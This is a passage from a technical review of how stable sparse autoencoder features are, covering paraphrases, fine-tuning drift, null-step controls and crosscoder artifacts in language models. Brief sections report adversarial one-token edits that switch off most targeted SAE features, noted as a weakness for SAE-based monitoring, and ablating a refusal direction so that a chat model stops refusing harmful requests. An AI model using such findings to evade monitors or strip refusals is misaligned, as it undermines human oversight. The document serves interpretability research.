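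Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to crowding at the cutoff. The share of texts on which the kth and (k+1)th scores differed by less than 0.01 rose from 10% to 27% and then 54%. But 0.01 is tiny compared with the effect of a paraphrase, since features with margins of around 1 still dropped out 45% of the time. A simpler explanation for part of the decline may be that a larger k activates weaker features, which have small margins. These would lower the average even if the features active at k = 32 stayed as stable as before.

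The sensitivity figures also depend on the test texts and the length of training. The SAE that scored 0.585 on the first set of paraphrases scored 0.467 on a larger set. In an SAE with 3,072 features and k = 32, rare-feature sensitivity fell from 0.802 after 200,000 training tokens to 0.650 after 10 million. Comparing the sensitivity of two SAEs therefore requires the same texts and similar training.

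### An attempt to repair unstable features

If features drop out because rivals overtake them, training could penalize the overtaking. Huang and colleagues call their version of this pairwise rank stabilization. For each feature that is on for a source text, the training procedure looks up its score on the paraphrase, aᵢ(x′), and compares it with B, a smooth average of the eight scores just below the paraphrase's cutoff. The extra loss is

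λ · max(0, 0.01 − (aᵢ(x′) − B))

averaged over the source's active features. It is zero when the feature beats its nearest rivals by at least 0.01. Otherwise, training pushes the feature's score up and the rivals' scores down.

On the 148 pairs used to choose λ and the number of rivals, rare-feature sensitivity rose from 0.585 to 0.707, a gain of 12.3 percentage points. With these settings fixed, the same SAEs showed a smaller gain of 8.8 points on 1,712 held-out pairs from new texts, from 0.467 to 0.555. Reconstruction error barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888.

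The supplementary test with unrelated texts shows that the repair made rare features more persistent but hardly more specific to the meaning of the text. After the repair, these features stayed on for a paraphrase of the same text 75.5% of the time, up from 69.0%. But they were also on for a paraphrase of a different text 50.7% of the time, up from 45.2%, so the gap between the two grew by only one percentage point.

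The repair didn't work by reducing crowding at the cutoff either. The share of texts with a gap below 0.01 was 54.0% before the repair and 54.4% after. When Huang and colleagues penalized small gaps directly, that share halved, but sensitivity dropped to 0.428. This result doesn't isolate the effect of crowding, because reconstruction error also quadrupled.

The repair did not help on Gemma 2 9B, where Huang and colleagues trained their own TopK SAEs with 65,536 features. Rare-feature sensitivity went from 0.647 to 0.639, a difference within the noise. On Qwen2.5 1.5B it rose slightly, from 0.929 to 0.946. They suggest, though this is untested, that a repair at the cutoff can do little on Gemma because only 18.6% of texts had a gap below 0.01. The share was 74.4% on Qwen, but sensitivity there was already too high to rise much.

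### Adding one adjective to a noun

Bolik and colleagues made much smaller edits than paraphrasing does, such as changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel". They built 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each and measured SAE features only at the noun. The noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its features, whereas it would have kept them all and gained some for "yellow" if features simply added up. The losses grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the model, but the first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

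SAEs can behave additively under simpler conditions. Bolik and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial hidden states, built by adding known directions. When they combined two directions, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly activated the features that each direction had activated alone. So using an SAE does not by itself explain the losses on real text.

They then sorted the lost features by how far their pre-activations had fallen, into near-zero (between −θ and θ) and negative (below −θ). The earlier figure of about 80% near-zero comes from the smallest Gemma 3 model.

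The result covers only the lost features that the same SAE had detected at an earlier layer. This group made up roughly 60% of all lost features in the middle layers and a smaller share at other depths. The result therefore accounts for about half of the losses at best, and the share that narrowly missed the threshold remains unknown.

Results differed in other models. In Mistral 7B, nearly all the lost features in this group had negative pre-activations. For GPT-2, Bolik and colleagues set θ to 0.1 because its TopK SAE has no learned thresholds. Neither category accounted for many of the lost features there. The rest must have had pre-activations above 0.1, which suggests that most dropped out because other features had higher pre-activations.

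Bolik and colleagues considered two possible causes of these losses. Adding "yellow" might disturb the scores of unrelated features, because feature directions overlap. To test this, they added random combinations of decoder directions to the noun's hidden state. In some layers of the Gemma models, this caused losses of a similar size, but it did not reproduce the way losses grew with depth. Alternatively, a specific feature might replace a general one, which researchers call absorption. But SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost features at broadly similar rates. Neither cause alone seems enough to explain the losses.

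### Texts written to match the feature

A paraphrase preserves a text's overall meaning, but a particular feature may respond to something else. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen passages that activate a feature and asked it for ten new passages of the same kind. Their sensitivity score for the feature is the share of new passages that activate it.

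They applied this to public JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell as width increased in seven SAE designs they tested at smaller sizes.

A feature may fail to fire because the new passage is a poor match. To check this, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 such passages with real activating passages and with passages written for other features, then had annotators rate them without knowing which was which. The annotators judged 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages. Most of the failures were therefore due to the feature rather than the passage. Features can also be unreliable even when their descriptions predict their activations well. Of 1,347 such features, 82 fired on at most half of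 the new passages.

These averages describe the more dependable features. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than fifteen activating examples in two million tokens and features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Together, these filters removed 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the million-feature ones, so the two averages cover quite different shares of their dictionaries. However, the decline with width remained when Tian and colleagues controlled for firing rate.

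Tian and colleagues' results differ from Huang and colleagues' in two ways. Width mattered in one study and hardly at all in the other, but the two studies covered very different sizes. The results on the number of active features are harder to reconcile. At a fixed width, Tian and colleagues found that SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity, while Huang and colleagues found the opposite for rare features.

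The choice of texts may explain this. Ten of Tian and colleagues' fifteen examples are the feature's strongest activations, so the new passages should also activate it strongly, and an SAE that allows more active features has a lower threshold for them to exceed. Huang and colleagues count every activation, including the weak ones that a larger k adds. If this explanation is right, allowing more active features would make strong activations more reliable but also add many unreliable weak ones. Neither paper tests this.

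### Changing a single word

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced one word of a text with a synonym. Across five combinations of model and SAE, the new text shared only 66% to 73% of its most active features with the original. But none of the features they tracked individually, which were those with the highest and lowest values, turned on or off. The margins would lead us to expect this, because a harmless edit reshuffles the weaker features but doesn't turn those far from the threshold on or off.

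A deliberate search for a damaging edit had a much larger effect. By changing a single token, Li and colleagues reduced the overlap to between 20% and 30% in their main experiment, and they could turn off about 90% of the features they targeted. A strong activation therefore offers limited protection against someone trying to manipulate the SAE's features, which matters if people use SAEs to monitor a model. These experiments don't measure how often ordinary text causes such changes.

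Li and colleagues conclude that the edits barely affected the model itself. Their evidence is a set of probes, each for one broad property, such as whether a prompt is harmful or whether a headline is about business. After the edits, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, which shows that the broad property survived. But the hidden state could have changed considerably in directions the probes don't measure, and some of the flipped features may have correctly reflected those changes.

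### When a feature should turn off

A feature that fires only on one particular word, such as "cat", should turn off when a paraphrase replaces that word. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) distinguishes these token-level features from concept-level features, which also fire on words with the same meaning, such as the Japanese for "cat". Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to use different words, which made such replacements likely in their study.

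In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the source text begins with "Story highlights", apparently a heading from a news website, and then reports what a woman said about her brother's favorite color. The paraphrase keeps the statement but drops the heading, and one rare feature falls from rank 128 to rank 205. They list this as a feature lost although the content survived, but they do not say what the feature responds to. If it responds to headings on news sites, it should have disappeared. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare features may track words or syntax that a paraphrase changes.

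Rare features may sit near the threshold more often than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting points. Features that did not reappear across SAEs fired less often on average, and their descriptions more often mentioned capital letters, punctuation or word fragments. Low sensitivity among rare features could therefore come partly from small margins and partly from what those features track.

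The adjective test has the same problem. Changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" separates the noun from "a", so a feature that tracks nouns directly after an article should turn off, even though the object is still a shovel.

The size of the fall in pre-activation helps separate the two explanations. When the word that a feature tracks disappears, its pre-activation should drop from well above the threshold to its usual background level. A borderline feature needs only a slight decrease to turn off. In the Gemma table above, features with margins below 0.196 lost 0.43 on average, so many of those flips probably involved small changes. About 14 features turned off despite margins above 7.584, so each of their pre-activations must have fallen by at least that much. These flips more likely reflect a real change in what the feature tracks, although only the texts could confirm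 it. Another check is to write paraphrases that keep the word and see whether the feature still turns off.

### Do some features really have two states?

If a feature were naturally either present or absent, its pre-activations would form two clusters with a gap between them, and a threshold in the gap would rarely mislabel anything. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Features Emerge as Discrete States* that some features are like this. They trained an SAE with 512 features on a model that compresses and rebuilds three-dimensional objects. Many features encoded position, but a typical feature was on for points within certain bands along an axis and off elsewhere, rather than varying smoothly. When they gradually removed one of these features, parts of the object disappeared and reappeared in another place instead of sliding there.

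Miao and colleagues then ran 848,000 ablations on 53,000 objects, removing a feature in steps of 5% and measuring the error in the rebuilt object. As more of the feature was removed, the error typically grew slowly at first, then quickly around one point, then slowly again. The features with the largest effect on the output had the sharpest transitions. The researchers propose that training favors such features because it updates a feature's direction most strongly when the feature's value is high.

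This is good evidence that the model's output can respond to a feature almost like a switch. But it doesn't show where the feature's pre-activations lie, because it only measures how the model responds when the feature is removed. The shape of the response may also come from the task, since the model has to decide whether each point in space is inside the object. Even a true switch need not occur at the SAE's threshold. For the features with the largest effect, the transition usually came when about half the feature's value had been removed. Miao and colleagues leave language models to future work.

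The evidence so far suggests that features in language models do not have two clean states. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) notes that many SAE features are uninterpretable when they are only weakly active, and responds by training SAEs whose features can only be 0 or 1. Weak activations would be uncommon if most features had two states, but they are the most common kind in the Gemma table. The row nearest the threshold has about 3.5 times as many active features per unit of margin as the row from 1.411 to 3.131.

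However, that count combines thousands of features with different scales, and it comes from averaged hidden states. A two-state feature that is on for half the tokens in a text would get an average score between its two states. Either effect could hide a gap between the on and off states of individual features. A fairer test would plot one feature's pre-activations over many single tokens. If few tokens lie near the threshold, the feature's on/off labels are reliable, even if other features in the same SAE flip often.

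## If a feature switches after fine-tuning, has the model changed?

Suppose we run the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning and read the hidden states from both runs with one frozen SAE. If a feature is on in one run and off in the other, the hidden state must have changed, because the text and the SAE stayed the same. That is a weak conclusion, since fine-tuning changes the hidden state at least slightly on almost every token. Researchers usually want to know whether the change was large, whether it concerns what the feature stands for, and whether a second fine-tuning run would reproduce it.

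### One frozen SAE, four fine-tuned models

Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school math problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three used 2,000 training examples and 100 test examples, while tool calling used 50 and 13. At intervals during training, Chopra compared each copy's hidden states and SAE codes on the task's test texts with the original model's. The table gives the final averages at layer 22, for an SAE with 262,144 features.

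| Task | Cosine of hidden states | Corresponding angle | Cosine of SAE codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.960 | 16.3° | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.968 | 14.5° | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.980 | 11.5° | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 12.6° | 0.873 |

The two cosines rank the tasks differently. WildJailbreak moved the hidden states less than tool calling, yet its codes changed far more. So code similarity depends on more than how far the hidden states move. It could also depend on the direction of the change and on the test texts, which differ between tasks and may leave more features near their thresholds in one task than another.

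### Flips that come from a simulation

Chopra also counted flips, but by pushing the original model's hidden states rather than comparing the two models' codes. To choose the pushes, Chopra subtracted the original hidden state from the fine-tuned one at each token, removed the average difference, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the remaining differences varied most. Chopra then pushed each of 500 hidden states from the original model by one standard deviation along each direction and counted the features that switched on or off. These flips show what a typical push along one direction would do. They don't reflect any shift that fine-tuning applied to all tokens alike, because subtracting the average removes it.

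Chopra compares the drift directions only with one another, without a random-direction control, and flags a direction as an outlier if it causes unusually many flips. Each push is one standard deviation long, so high-variance directions get longer pushes and are more likely to be flagged. For MultiNLI at layer 7, the first direction accounts for 79% of the variance, so its push is at least 1.9 times as long as any other. That direction would probably cause the most flips even if it had nothing to do with any feature. Pushing the same hidden states equally far in random directions, as in the check described earlier, would show how many flips come from length alone.

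The totals also depend on the method, which keeps the ten most frequently flipped features for each outlier direction. Chopra reports 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for WildJailbreak, and concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the model, but these totals are just ten times the number of outlier directions, three and one. The finding that 40% of the features flipped by MultiNLI at layer 22 concern computer code is based on four features out of ten.

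### Has the SAE exaggerated the change, or has cosine hidden it?

The gap between 0.960 and 0.557 may exist because the SAE's thresholds exaggerated a modest change or because the raw cosine understated a large one.

Two hidden states with a cosine of 0.960 can still differ substantially. If both have length 100, the vector between them has length 28. In 1,152 dimensions, a random vector of that length has a typical component of 0.8 along any one encoder direction of length 1. That would be enough to flip many borderline features, including most of those in the earlier example with the narrow spread.

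A large shared mean can also inflate the raw cosine. Suppose every hidden state consists of the same vector m plus a part that depends on the text, at right angles to m. If m accounts for a share p of the squared length in both models, and c is the cosine between the text-dependent parts, then

raw cosine = p + (1 − p) · c

With a raw cosine of 0.960, c is 0.92 if p is one half, 0.80 if p is 0.8, and 0.60 if p is 0.9. In the last case, the text-dependent parts would differ about as much as the SAE codes do. The shared part affects an SAE less because the SAE's constants can cancel it, so the two cosines in Chopra's comparison do not measure the same thing. Chopra does not report the mean's share, but large shared means do occur in late layers. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a data release for a smaller model, describes layer 23 of that model as "mean-dominated" and reports that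 no SAE reconstructed it acceptably.

The code cosine gives most weight to strongly active features, so borderline flips alone can hardly explain a value of 0.557. In a code with ten features at 10 and fifty at 1, replacing all fifty weak features with fifty previously inactive ones at the same value would still give a cosine of 0.95. A much lower value means that some strong features changed, or that features with high thresholds switched, which changes their values by large amounts.

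But the strong features can change without the meaning changing. The code cosine is computed as if all features were unrelated, even when their decoder directions nearly coincide. Suppose one feature is active before fine-tuning and a different one is active afterward, and their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.95. The code cosine is 0, but the vectors they add to the reconstruction have a cosine of 0.95. An SAE with 262,144 features for a hidden state of 1,152 entries could contain many such near-duplicates. Chopra found the drop in code similarity at all three widths tested, the narrowest with 16,384 features, so near-duplicates are unlikely to explain all of it.

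These explanations predict different results for measurements that Chopra did not report.

| Measurement | If the SAE exaggerates a modest change | If raw cosine hides a large change |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of hidden states after subtracting the original model's mean | Stays high | Falls well below 0.960 |
| Margins of the features that flipped | Close to zero in both models | Far from zero in at least one model |
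| Cosine of the reconstructions, with the mean subtracted | Stays high if near-duplicates swapped places | Falls |
| Code cosine after a random change of the same length | Falls about as far as with fine-tuning | Falls much less |

Both explanations could be partly right. The second row would be the most informative about individual features. The sorting by pre-activation that Bolik and colleagues used to compare prompts would also work for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

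Tracking a measure that has no threshold also helps. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measures drift by the angles between the subspaces that the hidden states occupy before and after fine-tuning. The paper checks this measure on Gemma 3 by tracking it during training alongside the distance between SAE codes at four layers. If the codes changed while the subspaces did not, the thresholds would be a plausible cause.

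Unchanged feature activations don't prove that the model is unchanged, either. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* splits each hidden state into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, and trains detectors on each part to tell whether a document was in the fine-tuning data. Detectors trained on the reconstruction performed worse, but those trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. So fine-tuning can leave traces in the hidden state that no SAE feature captures.

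### Does fine-tuning reuse features the model already had?

Even if the changes in SAE codes are real, they need interpreting. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate rather than creating new ones. They compared six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with their chat versions, which developers fine-tune to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features and k = 100 on the base models only, then applied them to the chat models.

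The SAEs carried over to the chat model fairly well. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. An earlier explanation was that the two models' hidden states are simply similar. To test it, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same text and kept only tokens where the cosine similarity between their hidden states was below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, the squared distance between the SAE's reconstruction and the chat model's hidden state was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' hidden states.

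That test is easy to pass. At a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between two vectors is at least 19% of either one's squared length, so any SAE with a squared reconstruction error below 19% of the hidden state's squared length will beat the base model's hidden state. The result shows that the SAE still works on these tokens, but an SAE could pass and still miss a new direction that accounts for a tenth of the hidden state's squared length.

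Galichin and colleagues then compared the sets of active features on the same tokens. Depending on the model and layer, the features active in both models made up 10% to 50% of those active in either. With 100 active features per model, the two share between 18 and 67. They argue that the SAE reconstructs the chat model too well for poor fit to explain the low overlap, and conclude that fine-tuning reassigns features. But crowding at the TopK cutoff could lower the overlap without harming the reconstruction. The study has no baseline for this, such as the overlap after a random change of the same size. They also measured only the tokens that changed most, so the overlap is probably higher on a typical token.

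The causal test on refusal is stronger evidence. Earlier work found that a single direction in the hidden state largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues computed this direction as the difference between the chat model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless instructions. They then looked for SAE features that were more active on harmful instructions, once using the chat model's hidden states and once using the base model's. For each model, they combined the top features' decoder directions to match the refusal direction as closely as possible.

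| | 64 features chosen from the chat model | 64 features chosen from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the combined direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding the combined direction | about 50% | under 5% |

Only five features appeared on both lists. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made a different set of existing features respond to harmful requests, and that these features mediate refusal.

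The intervention shows that a combination of directions learned from the base model can control refusal in the chat model. It does not quite show that the features on the chat list succeeded because they had drifted, since their combination was also closer to the refusal direction. The 64 features from the base model reached a cosine of 0.34 with that direction, about what the chat list reached with only 8 to 16 features (0.30 to 0.37). Galichin and colleagues report that the chat list controlled refusal successfully only with 32 or more features. Comparing combinations with equal cosines would separate the two explanations.

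The two lists also came from different prompt formats. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's features at the last token of its chat template and the base model's at a line break after the plain instruction. Some features may appear on only one list because of the format rather than fine-tuning. Running the chat model on the plain format would show how many.

The claim that fine-tuning creates nothing new is harder to test with this method. The best combination of 64 features left 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. An SAE also has far more directions than the hidden state has dimensions, so a combination of enough of them could approximate almost any vector, whether or not fine-tuning created it.

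*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) provides a counterexample from outside language models. It applies an SAE to the image representations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, before and after fine-tuning. The paper concludes that standard fine-tuning changes "the basis of the representation space" and not just how active the features are. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models partly reversed the shift. Anyone using a frozen SAE therefore needs to check its reconstruction error on the fine-tuned model. If the error has risen sharply, the SAE's features may no longer describe the model's representations well.

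### Refitting the SAE at every checkpoint

Another way to follow features through training is to refit the SAE as the model changes. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) fits SAEs to a series of saved checkpoints, using the fact that hidden states change little from one to the next. Researchers usually start each SAE from the previous one, so that feature 500 at one checkpoint is a continuation of feature 500 at the last. They then measure how far each feature's decoder direction has moved. Unlike a frozen SAE, a refitted one can adapt to a model that has drifted a long way. But the extra training can move a feature's direction even if the model stays the same.

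The null step measures that second effect. *Retraining Is the Confound*, an anonymous paper submitted for double-blind review, introduces it, and *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* contains the data and code. It works as follows:

1. Train an SAE on the base model.
2. For the real step, continue training that SAE on hidden states from a fine-tuned checkpoint, and measure how far the decoder directions move.
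3. For the null step, continue training the same SAE with the same recipe on hidden states from the unchanged base model, and measure the movement again.
4. Divide the movement in the null step by the movement in the real step.

For a JumpReLU SAE at layer 18, retraining on the unchanged model reproduced 95.1% of the apparent drift. Dead features, which never fire, get no updates, so their directions stay frozen and lower the average movement. Adjusting for them reduced the share to 91.3%. A study that skipped the null step of retraining on the unchanged model would have attributed all of the drift to fine-tuning, when there was evidence for only 5% to 9% of it.

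Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* suggests why retraining moves features so much. In a small model trained on modular arithmetic, the SAE's reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, but SAEs trained from different random starting points kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. An SAE's decoder directions can therefore still be changing after its error has stopped improving. If so, more training would move them whether or not the model had changed.

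The 91% figure is for one layer, one SAE design and one small model with a hidden size of 896. The release includes twelve repeats of the null step for most layers, but these vary only the SAE training. All the real steps use the same sequence of fine-tuned checkpoints, so we can't tell from them how much a second fine-tuning run would differ.

Equal distances can also hide a real effect. Suppose refitting on the fine-tuned model always moves a feature in the same direction, while refitting on the base model moves it in a different direction each time. The average distance could be the same in both cases, but only the consistent movement would be evidence of fine-tuning. The release includes decoder directions from four real and four null series at layer 18 so researchers can compare directions as well as distances.

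Refitting an SAE can also show whether a feature changed because of the fine-tuned model or because of the new data. Researchers at Anthropic described a method on the Transformer Circuits Thread that refits the SAE on the new data and on the fine-tuned model in separate steps. They used it to find features linked to hidden behaviors that they had deliberately trained into a model.

A frozen SAE avoids the retraining problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses one TopK SAE for 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5 1.5B, so each feature keeps the same direction throughout. Chopra's comparison also has this advantage, and the null step does not count against it.

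### Noise between fine-tuning runs

Neither a frozen SAE nor a null step shows whether another fine-tuning run would have the same effect. Two runs with the same data and settings produce somewhat different models, because the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights are random. To measure how much this randomness matters, Chen, Le and colleagues (*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B to call software functions, with several runs for each of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning.

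Chen and colleagues compared pairs of features instead of counting flips of single features. They used frozen SAEs at layers 14 and 22 and looked at pairs, one feature from each layer, that were active together on 500 ordinary texts. They weighted each pair by the average product of its two activations and kept the 10,000 strongest. The table gives their distances as the number of pairs, out of 10,000, that differ between two models.

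| Method | Pairs that differ, base model and fine-tuned run | Pairs that differ, two runs of the same method | Runs farther from the base than any two runs are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 294–317 | 175–194 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 161–171 | 151–165 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 161–181 | 154–170 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 161–187 | 149–167 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 172–197 | 180–201 | 0 of 5 |

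SFT clearly changed the model more than rerunning SFT did, and Chen and colleagues found the same on Llama 3.1 8B. But two SFT runs differed from each other by more than half as much as either differed from the base model, so a researcher who studied only one run could easily attribute to SFT a difference that another run would not have. With DPO, the differences were about as large as those between reruns, and with GRPO they were no larger.

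GRPO still changed the model, since it raised accuracy on the task by 36 percentage points. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on function calls but compared feature pairs on ordinary text, so the change may not show up in the texts they used. They also point out that this comparison cannot rule out a change that all the runs share. If the runs differed from the base model only by independent noise, two runs should differ from each other in about twice as many pairs as either differs from the base. With DPO and GRPO, the two counts were about equal. The runs may share a real change, or the same borderline pairs may drop out of the top 10,000 whenever the model is disturbed.

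Borderline pairs are a serious problem for this measure. When Chen and colleagues analyzed the same model on a different type of GPU, the set of strongest pairs changed by about as much as it did between two fine-tuning runs. Different GPUs round calculations slightly differently, which is apparently enough to reorder nearly tied pairs. An earlier version of their analysis mixed GPU types and seemed to show that DPO's effect grew with training. The pattern disappeared when they used one type throughout, and they withdrew the claim.

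The number of runs limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. Suppose fine-tuning did nothing beyond what a rerun does, so that the base model was like one more run. With k runs there would then be k + 1 models, and each would be equally likely to be the odd one out. The chance that it happens to be the base model is at most

p = 1/(k + 1)

regardless of how far away the base model is. Four runs can give at best p = 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Chen and colleagues later did 20 SFT runs, and all 20 were farther from the base model than any two were from each other, which gives p = 1/21. The assumption behind the formula is not literally true, because every run starts from the base model. Chopra reports one run per task, so there is no way to tell how much of the drop to 0.557 a second run on MultiNLI would repeat. The code similarity between two such runs would be a useful yardstick.

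Chen and colleagues cite another example of unstable results, a feature that ranked first in only one of five seeded runs in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts in which one person gives something to another, and the model had to name the recipient. They then ranked SAE features by how differently the features activated on failures and successes. This example illustrates a different kind of noise, because nothing was fine-tuned and the five seeds produced five samples of prompts for the same model.

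In the original sample, the top feature was labeled "cryptographic keys", and it fired almost only when the object being given was "the keys". Its average activations on failures and successes differed by 2.93 standard deviations. The next two features had differences of 2.90 and 2.89, so a slightly different set of prompts was enough to change the order. In the other four samples, the top features were ones that had ranked second (twice), third and fifth in the original. The failures were much more stable, with GPT-2 getting between 75% and 93% of the "keys" prompts wrong in every sample. Someone who reported only the top feature would have named four different features across the five samples, all for the same weakness in the same model.

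## Can training create features that only one of two models seems to have?

An SAE trained on a base model has no features for anything that fine-tuning adds. A crosscoder addresses this by using one sparse dictionary, trained on the hidden states of both models, in which some features can belong to only one model. But the original training loss also produces features that seem to belong to only one model when both models represent the same thing.

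### One activation, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Suppose we run the same text through a base model and its chat version and take the hidden states x_base and x_chat at the same token and layer. The encoder combines the two, so each feature gets a single activation:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ,base · x_base + wᵢ,chat · x_chat + bᵢ)

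Each model has its own decoder:

x̂_base = c_base + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,base

x̂_chat = c_chat + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,chat

A feature is therefore on for both models or off for both, and any difference between the models has to appear in the decoders. If a feature contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction, its base decoder direction should have a length of zero. The relative norm difference measures this. In the form used by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, it is

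Δᵢ = ½ · (1 + (‖dᵢ,chat‖ − ‖dᵢ,base‖) / max(‖dᵢ,chat‖, ‖dᵢ,base‖))

Δ equals 1 when the base decoder is zero, 0 when the chat decoder is zero, and 0.5 when the two have the same length. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only feature's base decoder is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder.

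Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three distinct groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model. Most of the model-specific features had no clear meaning, even though they seemed to show what fine-tuning had added and removed.

### Complete shrinkage

The original crosscoder minimizes

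‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,chat‖)

The last term is an L1 penalty, and it charges a feature separately for what it adds to each model. Suppose a concept lies along the same direction in both models, with a strength of 10 in the chat model and 3 in the base model whenever it is present. Let one feature represent it, contributing C to the chat reconstruction and B to the base reconstruction. With λ = 8, the loss is

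(10 − C)² + 8C + (3 − B)² + 8B

The chat part is smallest at C = 6. The base part is 24 if the feature contributes the full 3, 12 if it contributes 1, and 9 if it contributes nothing. Training therefore sets the base decoder to zero, and Δ becomes 1, even though the base model represents the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage, and in this example it happens to any concept with a strength of λ/2 = 4 or less in one of the models.

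The problem comes from adding the two lengths, so the clear separation into three groups is partly a product of the penalty. If the penalty instead used the length of both decoders stacked into one vector, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), the best solution would shrink both contributions by the same factor, to about 6.2 and 1.9. Δ would then be 0.85, outside the chat-only range. Lindsey and colleagues suggested this version for cases where finding model-specific features doesn't matter. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues confirm in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that it doesn't yield exclusive features.

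### Latent decoupling

The penalty can also split one shared concept into two features. Suppose a concept has a strength of 5 whenever it is present in a model. Out of 100 tokens, it is present in both models on 60, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on 20. The table compares two ways to represent the concept exactly, using decoder directions of length 1.

| | Shared, chat-only and base-only features | Chat-only and base-only features |
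|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty, divided by λ | 60 × 10 + 40 × 5 = 800 | 80 × 5 + 80 × 5 = 800 |
| Number of activations | 100 | 160 |
| Features used | 3 | 2 |

Both solutions have the same L1 loss, and the second leaves a feature free to represent something else. But the second solution's chat-only feature is misleading, because on 60 of the 80 tokens where it fires, the base model represents the same concept through the other feature. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. BatchTopK limits the number of activations, so it favors the first solution if the dictionary has room for the third feature.

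One L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, so they may reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept. In the other pairs, the contexts overlapped more, as expected from decoupling.

### Latent Scaling

In both examples, the chat-only feature's direction is also present in the base model's hidden state. Latent Scaling, which Minder and colleagues developed to detect this, asks how much of the feature we should add to best match the base model. Let d be the feature's chat decoder direction and f_t its activation on token t. We look for the factor β that minimizes

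Σ_t ‖β f_t d − x_t‖²

where x_t is the base model's hidden state. Expanding the square gives

β² ‖d‖² Σ_t f_t² − 2β Σ_t f_t (d · x_t) + constant

and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ_t f_t (d · x_t) / (‖d‖² Σ_t f_t²)

We then compute β again with the chat model's hidden states and divide the base value by the chat value. The denominators cancel, leaving

ν = Σ_t f_t (d · x_base,t) / Σ_t f_t (d · x_chat,t)

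ν compares how strongly the two models' hidden states point along d when the feature fires. A value near zero means the direction is nearly absent from the base model on those tokens, and a value near one means it is about as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

Two further ratios distinguish the artifacts. The reconstruction ratio ν_r is computed from the crosscoder's reconstructions instead of the hidden states, so it is high when other features represent the concept in the base model. The error ratio ν_ε is computed from what remains of each hidden state after subtracting every other feature's contribution, so it is high when the base model contains the concept but no feature represents it there.

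| Chat-only feature | ν_r | ν_ε |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage example | 0 | 0.3 |
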